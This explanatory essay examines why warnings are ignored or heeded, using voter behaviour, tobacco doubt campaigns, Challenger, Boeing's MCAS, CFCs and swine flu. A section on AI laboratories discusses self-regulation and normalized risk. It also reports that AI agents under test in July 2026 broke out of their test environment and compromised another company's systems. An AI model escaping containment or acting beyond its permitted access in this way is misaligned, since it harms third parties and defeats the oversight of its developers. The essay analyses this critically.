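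Guarantees and brands work best for faults that appear soon and often. A driver discovers a bad gearbox within months and complains to the dealer. Someone who buys an insecure program may never have a break-in, or may have one and never learn which program let the attacker in. Most of the dangers in this history are rare or slow to appear, so these remedies are weakest against them.

### Do voters punish prevention?

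Governments can step in where markets fail, but politicians may gain little from preventing a disaster that voters never see. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 American counties with federal spending there over the three years before each election. The study counted relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defences. To isolate the effect of the money, it compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings.

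Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. Between 1985 and 2004, the government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

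The $7 figure has a margin of error from roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the lowest value exceeds the cost. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably do somewhat less good because governments tend to fund the most urgent work first.

Despite the article's title, short-sightedness alone doesn't explain the result well, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the full three years. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris, and nearly all preparedness spending is collective. They also had little preparedness spending to notice, since outside firefighting it never averaged more than $1.59 per person over three years. In the late 1990s the government tried a more visible approach, giving 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local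 projects. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote was 1.9 points more favourable there than elsewhere, but Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

Some later studies of elections reached similar conclusions. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) found that disasters reduced French mayors' chances of re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans limited the damage to local budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them. *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences* (Choi, Noy and Sedai, 2025) found that severe disasters cost the American president's party votes and that federal disaster declarations won many of them back. This second study supports the finding on relief but doesn't test the one on preparedness.

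The main challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans. Of those surveyed, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. In a second survey in 2023, after the worst of the Covid pandemic, respondents still preferred prevention.

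People can overstate their good intentions in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 per cent of the disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums put to them by state legislatures. The 82 per cent represents only nine out of eleven referendums, and some of those votes followed a recent disaster. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters care only about relief.

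The two sets of findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents knew what each governor had spent, but in a real election few voters know whether anyone has reinforced the local levee, while a relief cheque comes in the post. In an experiment reported in *Prevention or relief?* (2026), Americans who read about a policy for a fictional town facing a flood also did not support relief more than prevention.

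Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness, but when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Doubts about prevention can be reasonable. In the mathematical model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), politicians know their own motives but voters don't. A corrupt politician may favour a dam because of the building contracts. Because voters can't tell corrupt politicians from honest ones, even fully rational voters can punish spending that would have protected them.

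A politician who wants to spend on prevention therefore has a better chance than the 2009 results suggest, but has to make the work visible. Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the surveys, gave similar advice in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). He thought a backlash was unlikely if the spending was not wasteful, had bipartisan support and came with an explanation of why it was needed.

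All these studies concern floods, storms and epidemics, where taxpayers pay for most prevention. Rules on asbestos or farm antibiotics put the cost on particular industries instead. These industries have far more at stake than any single voter and can organise against the rules, as farmers and drug makers did against the 1977 American proposal on farm antibiotics.

### Paying for doubt

An industry that profits from delay only has to keep the safety of its product in doubt, rather than prove that the product is safe. If a new rule would cost the industry $100 million a year, a $5 million campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of one more year's delay by five percentage points.

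Oreskes and Conway (2011), in *Merchants of Doubt*, trace the strategy of casting doubt on scientific evidence to the American tobacco companies. In the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking caused cancer, the companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, whose head, John Hill, advised them to do this. The companies paid for research, recruited respected scientists and called for more study. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway found the same methods, and sometimes the same scientists, in later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming.

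Raising doubt works because scientists are supposed to question one another's results. There is always another study to do, and a regulator who has promised to wait for proof can't easily explain why the existing evidence is enough. Doubt also protects a company in court, because victims must prove the cause to collect damages. In the rule for postponing repairs, doubt keeps the company's share of the loss low and makes the chance of failure look smaller than it is.

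The evidence about tobacco is unusually good because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. These documents show what executives privately believed while telling the public something else. Few other industries have had to disclose as much, so elsewhere it is often harder to tell a dishonest campaign from an honest disagreement. A company that pays for research may also turn out to be right.

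Some of the book's details are also disputed. Oreskes and Conway accuse the physicist William Nierenberg of playing down the danger of global warming in a 1983 report for the National Academy of Sciences. His son Nicolas and two co-authors replied in 2010 that the report reflected the whole committee's views. Even in the book's account, money is only part of the explanation. Several of its main figures were Cold War physicists who opposed regulation on principle and saw environmental rules as a step towards socialism.

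Estimating how many years such campaigns added is harder still. Tobacco companies clearly tried to delay regulation, but smokers' habits, tax revenue and farm jobs also hindered it. Other delays happened without such a campaign. British officials were more enthusiastic about antibiotics in animal feed than many farmers were, and firms selling Y2K repairs in the 1990s profited from alarm about the bug rather than doubt about it.

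## How do organisations come to accept a danger they have already recorded?

In some organisations, nobody compares the danger of a known fault with the cost of repairing it. Staff find the fault, record it, study it and judge it tolerable, and each year without a disaster makes them surer that they were right. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this acceptance of departures from safe practice the normalization of deviance, an idea she developed while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

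### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, with the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the trouble back to a 1977 test in which the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. If it opened far enough, the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the two sides were still arguing about its size in 1985. Unlike the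 warnings of Deane, Bemer and Fleming, Ray's stayed in internal memos.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring about 0.28 inches thick, and officials did not discuss the damage at the next pre-launch review. After gas damaged two more rings in February 1984, Thiokol, which made the boosters, assessed how much damage was tolerable. It calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying the shuttle with that margin of about 5 per cent.

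In April 1985 a ring in the nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held but was also damaged. NASA imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious safety problems, and the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row. Managers thought that a leak test had missed the bad seal because its pressure was too low, so they raised the test pressure, even though they knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The share of flights with damage in that joint had risen from 12 to 56 per cent after an earlier pressure increase, and it now reached 88 per cent.

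Cold made the rings stiff. The coldest launch before Challenger's final flight, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, caused some of the worst ring damage up to then. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back. At 100°F it kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

The night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The managers compared the temperatures of flights on which gas had damaged the seals between booster segments. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern, but the managers had left out the undamaged flights. Including them would have shown that seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers,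 and Challenger took off with its seals at about 31°F (−1°C).

### A gamble or a mistake?

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she, like many people, took the report to mean that managers had broken the rules and knowingly gambled, and that she chose the case as an example of misconduct. Thirteen months into her research, she discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that managers issued after an extra engineering review. The words "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts.

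Vaughan also found that engineers and managers had mostly agreed. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves prepared the earlier analyses that called the damage acceptable. Each time they noticed damage, they formally reported it as a possible danger, analysed it, formally accepted the risk and flew again. The damage they accepted in one round became the standard for judging the next.

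Money helped keep this cycle going. Congress had approved the shuttle on the promise that frequent flights would pay for most of it, so anyone who wanted a delay needed strong evidence. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the seals, because losing a booster at sea was expensive. NASA's structure also hid how serious the problem was. Reviews began with day-long arguments over thick packs of charts, but at the top level they were cut to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, since it happens without anyone hiding anything. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

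Vaughan spent about ten years on the Challenger case, while the commission had three months, and she found a clear instance of hindsight bias in its work. Fifteen working engineers were on the final call, and the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Still, her account fits the years of gradual acceptance better than the last few weeks. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the seal problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. He later told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, complained to Vaughan that she made the engineers "sound like puppets".

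The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence of how risky it was. Even if each flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The flight record therefore could not show whether the shuttle was reasonably safe or extremely dangerous. The damaged O-rings were much better evidence of the risk.

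In her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident, because NASA was again short of money and under pressure to fly. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA treated the damage as a maintenance job. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that after Challenger NASA had replaced managers, rewritten procedures and set up a new safety office, but local safety staff still relied on the programmes they checked for funding. The second accident supports her view that replacing individuals is not enough, though this support is not fully independent, because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated the accident.

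### Turner, Perrow and the disagreement over remedies

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters often follow a long incubation period in which warning signs accumulate but don't fit what people believe about hazards. He called these disasters "failures of foresight". One of his cases was Aberfan, where a heap of colliery waste that local people had complained about for years buried a Welsh school in 1966. In passages quoted in the article *Barry Turner*, he also observed that powerful organisations can decide which hazards officially count.

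Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually fail however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning a failure spreads before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood what was happening until part of the core had melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* fairly objects that something still has to go wrong before complexity and tight coupling can cause an accident.

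Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident. A single part failed in a way that engineers had predicted, and their managers overruled them. He later criticised Vaughan for putting too much weight on culture and too little on power.

Perrow and Vaughan also disagree about the remedy. Perrow wanted society to abandon technologies whose accidents are both unavoidable and catastrophic, including nuclear power, and he warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complex. Vaughan thinks that organisations can stop themselves from gradually accepting danger if they fund safety staff separately and bring in outsiders who notice what insiders take for granted. She calls both shuttle accidents preventable because the warning signs had built up for years, though she accepts that no organisation can avoid every mistake. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that the safety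 engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same kinds of system as Perrow but is more confident that better design can help. Lifeboats, for example, can save passengers even if the shipbuilder did not foresee how the ship would sink.

Vaughan's explanation also implies that punishment has limited effect. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she points out that deterrence assumes people weigh the consequences. Doubling a company's liability changes little if its engineers sincerely believe that the chance of failure is close to zero, although it might encourage the company to check that belief.

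### Organisations that resisted the drift

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They chose American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a large power utility. Staff there treated small errors as signs of larger trouble and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

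*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares NASA with American air traffic control. Both were short of money and worked to tight schedules, but air traffic control had avoided repeated catastrophes. One important difference is that controllers handle standard aircraft, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment, so surprises were so common at NASA that a new one did not stand out.

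Even this safety record ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found more than 15,000 recorded cases of planes and helicopters passing close to each other there since October 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. A good safety record can therefore hide the same gradual acceptance of danger, and researchers who choose organisations for their good records may be choosing some that were partly lucky.

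### How Boeing came to check itself

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new plane, because Airbus was about to sell a more efficient rival. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing gave MCAS more power during development and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

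The FAA also certifies new aircraft, and it had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Relying on the maker's staff is practical because they know the plane best, but decades of success had led the FAA to trust Boeing where it should have checked for itself. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers when those engineers raised concerns.

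Gradual drift explains only part of this case. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unrepaired design could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA made that decision deliberately, knowing the danger, which makes it much more like the rule for postponing a repair than like gradual drift.

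### The case against AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are drifting in the same way. They draw four mechanisms from research on Challenger and similar disasters. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove the danger. The second is false assurance from past success, where people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The third is Vaughan's structural secrecy, and the fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators grow too close to the firms they regulate.

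| Mechanism | Evidence offered about AI laboratories | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between companies and between the United States and China | Shows a motive, but no decision to release a model |
| False assurance | Reliance on benchmark scores and uneventful releases; a security incident in July 2026 | Shows a danger, but not how staff came to accept it |
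| Structural secrecy | Public statements by safety researchers who resigned | First-hand, but from people who left |
| Erosion of oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | Well documented, but does not show a decline |

The evidence on production pressure is the thinnest. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite in support were published in 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so those three can't show how today's AI companies decide.

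OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure, but showing normalization would also require records of earlier, smaller escapes that staff had noticed and judged acceptable.

The researchers who resigned come closest to such evidence. They include Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, and William Saunders, who testified to the US Senate in 2024. Several described standards slipping as successive releases went well. But people who resign in protest are a self-selected group, like the seven engineers who testified about Challenger, and colleagues who stayed may remember the same decisions differently.

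"Erosion" is probably the wrong word for AI oversight. The FAA had decades of authority to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic. Their comparison with Boeing still holds because in both cases the maker judges its own product.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot "offer a smoking gun" and that the same facts would fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI companies discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Vaughan could follow the changing standard for O-ring damage from flight to flight because a presidential commission had forced NASA to hand over its files, but nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records.

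The choice of cases is a further weakness. Barkett and colleagues picked Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because they ended in disaster. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare, but it doesn't give that rate either. NASA's own history suggests that most accepted faults do not lead to disaster. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same danger rating as the booster joints, and engineers routinely accepted anomalies in many components. Over 135 flights, two of those accepted problems each destroyed a shuttle.

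Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of AI companies' published safety policies to tell learning from normalization. If a company is learning, its rules should change after new findings about safety, whereas they should loosen after competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance. This comparison doesn't require access to internal files, but the results could be hard to interpret because a competitor's new model can also provide new information about safety.

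## Do the famous cases mislead, since other warnings were heeded or proved wrong?

Investigators studied Challenger, asbestos and the Texas freezes so closely because people died. When authorities heed a warning in time, there is no disaster to investigate, and when a warning turns out to be wrong, most people forget it. A history based on the remembered cases will therefore be full of experts who were right and officials who didn't listen, even if most warnings turn out differently. We can't tell from it how often authorities delay, or how often delay is a mistake.

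Suppose experts publish 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true. Authorities act on 80 of the true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones, and ignore the rest. A historian who looks for disasters that followed an ignored warning will find 20, and in all 20 the experts were right. Yet the authorities acted on 80 per cent of the true warnings, and 98 per cent of the warnings they ignored (810 of 830) were false. The historian would find the same 20 disasters if experts had issued only 20 warnings, all true, and authorities had ignored every one.

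Even at 98 per cent, ignoring the warnings may not have been wise. If each precaution costs a hundredth of the harm it prevents, 830 precautions cost as much as 8.3 disasters, which is much less than the cost of 20.

The European Environment Agency admitted in 2001 that all its case studies were "false negatives", dangers that governments had wrongly treated as harmless. A fuller collection needs cases in all four cells of this table.

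| | The danger was real | The predicted disaster did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities acted | CFCs and the ozone layer | US swine flu vaccination, 1976 |
| Authorities did not act | Asbestos before 1931 | *Famine 1975!*, a forecast of 1967 |

Cases can be hard to classify. People still disagree about Y2K because little happens after either a successful repair or a needless one. Writers have classified ozone in three different ways. The European Environment Agency included it among its late lessons, a 1994 book called it a false alarm, and many people consider it the best example of a warning that governments heeded.

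### The ozone layer from 1974 to 2026

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that chemists developed around 1930 for refrigerators. They don't burn and are hardly poisonous, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on where the gas ends up. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys it, so it drifts up to the stratosphere over many years. There, ultraviolet light breaks it apart and releases chlorine, which attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation:

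Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to start again. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Some people acted quickly. American shoppers bought fewer sprays, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its spray cans in 1975. The United States banned them in most sprays in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway introduced similar bans. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, even as estimates of the danger fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone. By 1984 its estimate was between 2 and 4 per cent. Someone judging the warning that year could reasonably have called it exaggerated.

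In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone thinning from three millimetres to two. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had marked them as possible errors. Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause, but they had expected a slow, slight loss around the world, not a hole over Antarctica. Researchers later found that icy clouds in the polar winter convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

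Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, which would have let chlorine keep building up. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and nearly all production ended by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The delay was therefore 22 years for the countries that used most of the CFCs, and 36 for the world. Even 22 years was slow, though much shorter than the 101 years Britain took to ban asbestos.

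Countries have now phased out more than 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls, Meteorological Technology International reported. The gases already in the air last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 scientific assessment that forecast ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of the year and may change those dates.

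The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, measured the seventh-largest hole in 48 years, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. It attributed the size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trap the cold air needed for ozone destruction. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 levels.

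The treaty still lets factories use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw material for other products, and some of the gas escapes, which could slow the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann et al. (2026) put the typical loss at 3.6 per cent of production, compared with 0.5 per cent in their reference case. If it stays that high, recovery outside the polar regions could take about seven years longer. In that scenario, total emissions stop falling around 2045, according to MIT.

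### Why CFCs were easier to give up than asbestos

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of them, but CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, and it could expect to sell the replacements too. It had resisted regulation for over a decade, but in 1986 it backed international limits.

Substitutes for CFCs were only partly available. Spray cans could use cheap gases such as butane, so governments restricted CFCs there first. Nothing comparable was on sale for refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The substitutes therefore came partly because of the rules, and a government that waited for them before regulating might have waited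 a long time.

The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075. It put the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country joined in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used these figures to explain why the United States was much less enthusiastic about climate treaties. Under the rule for postponing a repair, the country bore enough of the loss from CFCs to justify paying for its own repair.

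Leaded petrol suggests that having few producers and a possible substitute is not enough for a warning to be heeded. Doctors warned publicly in 1925 that lead from car exhausts would poison people. Only a few companies made the additive, and alcohol could do much the same job in an engine, but American regulators didn't remove most of the lead until the 1980s. The additive was the main business of its American maker, the Ethyl Corporation, whereas DuPont could do without CFCs. That difference may matter more than the number of producers, though two cases are too few to be sure.

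Asteroid surveys are a less famous example of a warning that authorities heeded. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs, and astronomers began to argue for a systematic search. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal a couple of years late, spending a few million dollars a year, and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but more than half were still undiscovered at the deadline.

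### Swine flu in 1976 and the famine of 1975

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of influenza similar to the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. One soldier died, and tests suggested that the virus had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits. People under fifty had no antibodies against it. Previous new strains had led to major epidemics, and a popular theory held that these came every eleven years, so the next was due around 1977. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

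The programme vaccinated between 40 and 45 million people in ten weeks, and the epidemic never came. Officials stopped it on 16 December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* gives a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else. For 40 million people, that means 200 to 400 cases. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

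David Sencer, who had recommended the programme as director of the Center for Disease Control, lost his job in February 1977. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) still defended the decision, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They were defending their own work, but a rough calculation gives their argument some support. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar cost, a $137 million programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. This calculation leaves out the cost of the side effects and lawsuits.

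The plan's main weakness was committing the government to injecting people before anyone had seen a second outbreak. One member of Sencer's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until another outbreak occurred. Sencer thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Officials knew of the British results and reconsidered the programme several times, but went ahead.

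The American government mostly ignored the warning in *Famine 1975!* (1967). William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that growing populations would bring mass starvation to poor countries by the mid-1970s. They wanted the United States to send grain only to countries it could still save, and they considered India, Egypt and Haiti beyond help. They also argued that no new farming method would arrive in time. But India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted high-yielding varieties. Bangladesh and Ethiopia had famines in the 1970s, but India did not, and cutting off its food aid in the late 1960s could have caused one.

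Defenders of the Paddocks could say that governments rejected the Paddocks' remedy but took the danger seriously. Fear of famine was one reason donors paid for the new seeds, and President Lyndon Johnson held back grain shipments to make India invest more in farming. A forecast that frightens people into preventing a disaster will look false afterwards, so it is sometimes hard to tell a false alarm from a successful warning.

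### Judging a decision after the outcome

Knowing how they ended makes it easy to call Ford's programme foolish and the Montreal Protocol wise. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much such knowledge changes people's judgement. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent, although he had asked them to judge from the same account. Students told that some other outcome had happened also rated that outcome as more likely. In a further experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and most of the bias remained.

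Later research supports him, though the effect is moderate. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. A replication of the 1975 work, with methods registered in advance, found the effect again in 2021.

In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a decision much closer to the ones in this history, whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood. Among people who judged the decision in advance, 24 per cent thought the city should pay. Among those told that it had not paid and that the flood had come, 57 per cent called the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made practically no difference.

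Dated documents give some protection against this bias, because nobody can add to Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos after the event. But historians already know the outcome when they choose which documents to call warnings. Many writers on Y2K credit a 1971 article with a warning about the year 2000 that it does not contain. To judge fairly the officials who ignored Deane, we would need to know what other dangers factory inspectors reported to them in those years and how many proved serious.

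### Four false alarms out of 88

For the first *Late lessons* volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that Y2K was a candidate for later study. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched the literature for regulations that critics had called unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume builds on that work and lists 88 cases.

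They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. Four cases met both conditions. The numbers below are counts of the verdicts in their list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
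| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned a sweetener, a method of preserving food and a crop disease. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, although it proved safe for consumers. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize in case the previous year's blight returned just as severely, but it did much less damage.

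Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They suggested that some industries deliberately dismiss real dangers as scares, and that regulators already work under rules that make hasty action difficult. Both explanations are plausible, but four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because the 88 cases are complaints that critics chose to publish. Half of them are unsettled or never led to regulation. Among the cases Hansen and Tickner classed as real or false, one in eight was false.

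The classification is disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the attempt to count false alarms an excellent idea but argued that the criteria could label a nonexistent risk "real". He objected, for example, that the 2007 study had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. The standard for a false alarm is also hard to meet, because showing that something is harmless takes much longer than raising a suspicion. Mobile phones, for example, counted as unsettled in 2013, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that they probably do not cause brain cancer.

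The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained on Cambridge Network that the definition excludes scares that regulators did not act on. The group wrongly said that the study had called the MMR vaccine's safety unsettled, but it had a point about the exclusion. British health officials kept recommending the vaccine, so a count limited to regulations misses the harm done when frightened parents refused it and vaccination rates fell.

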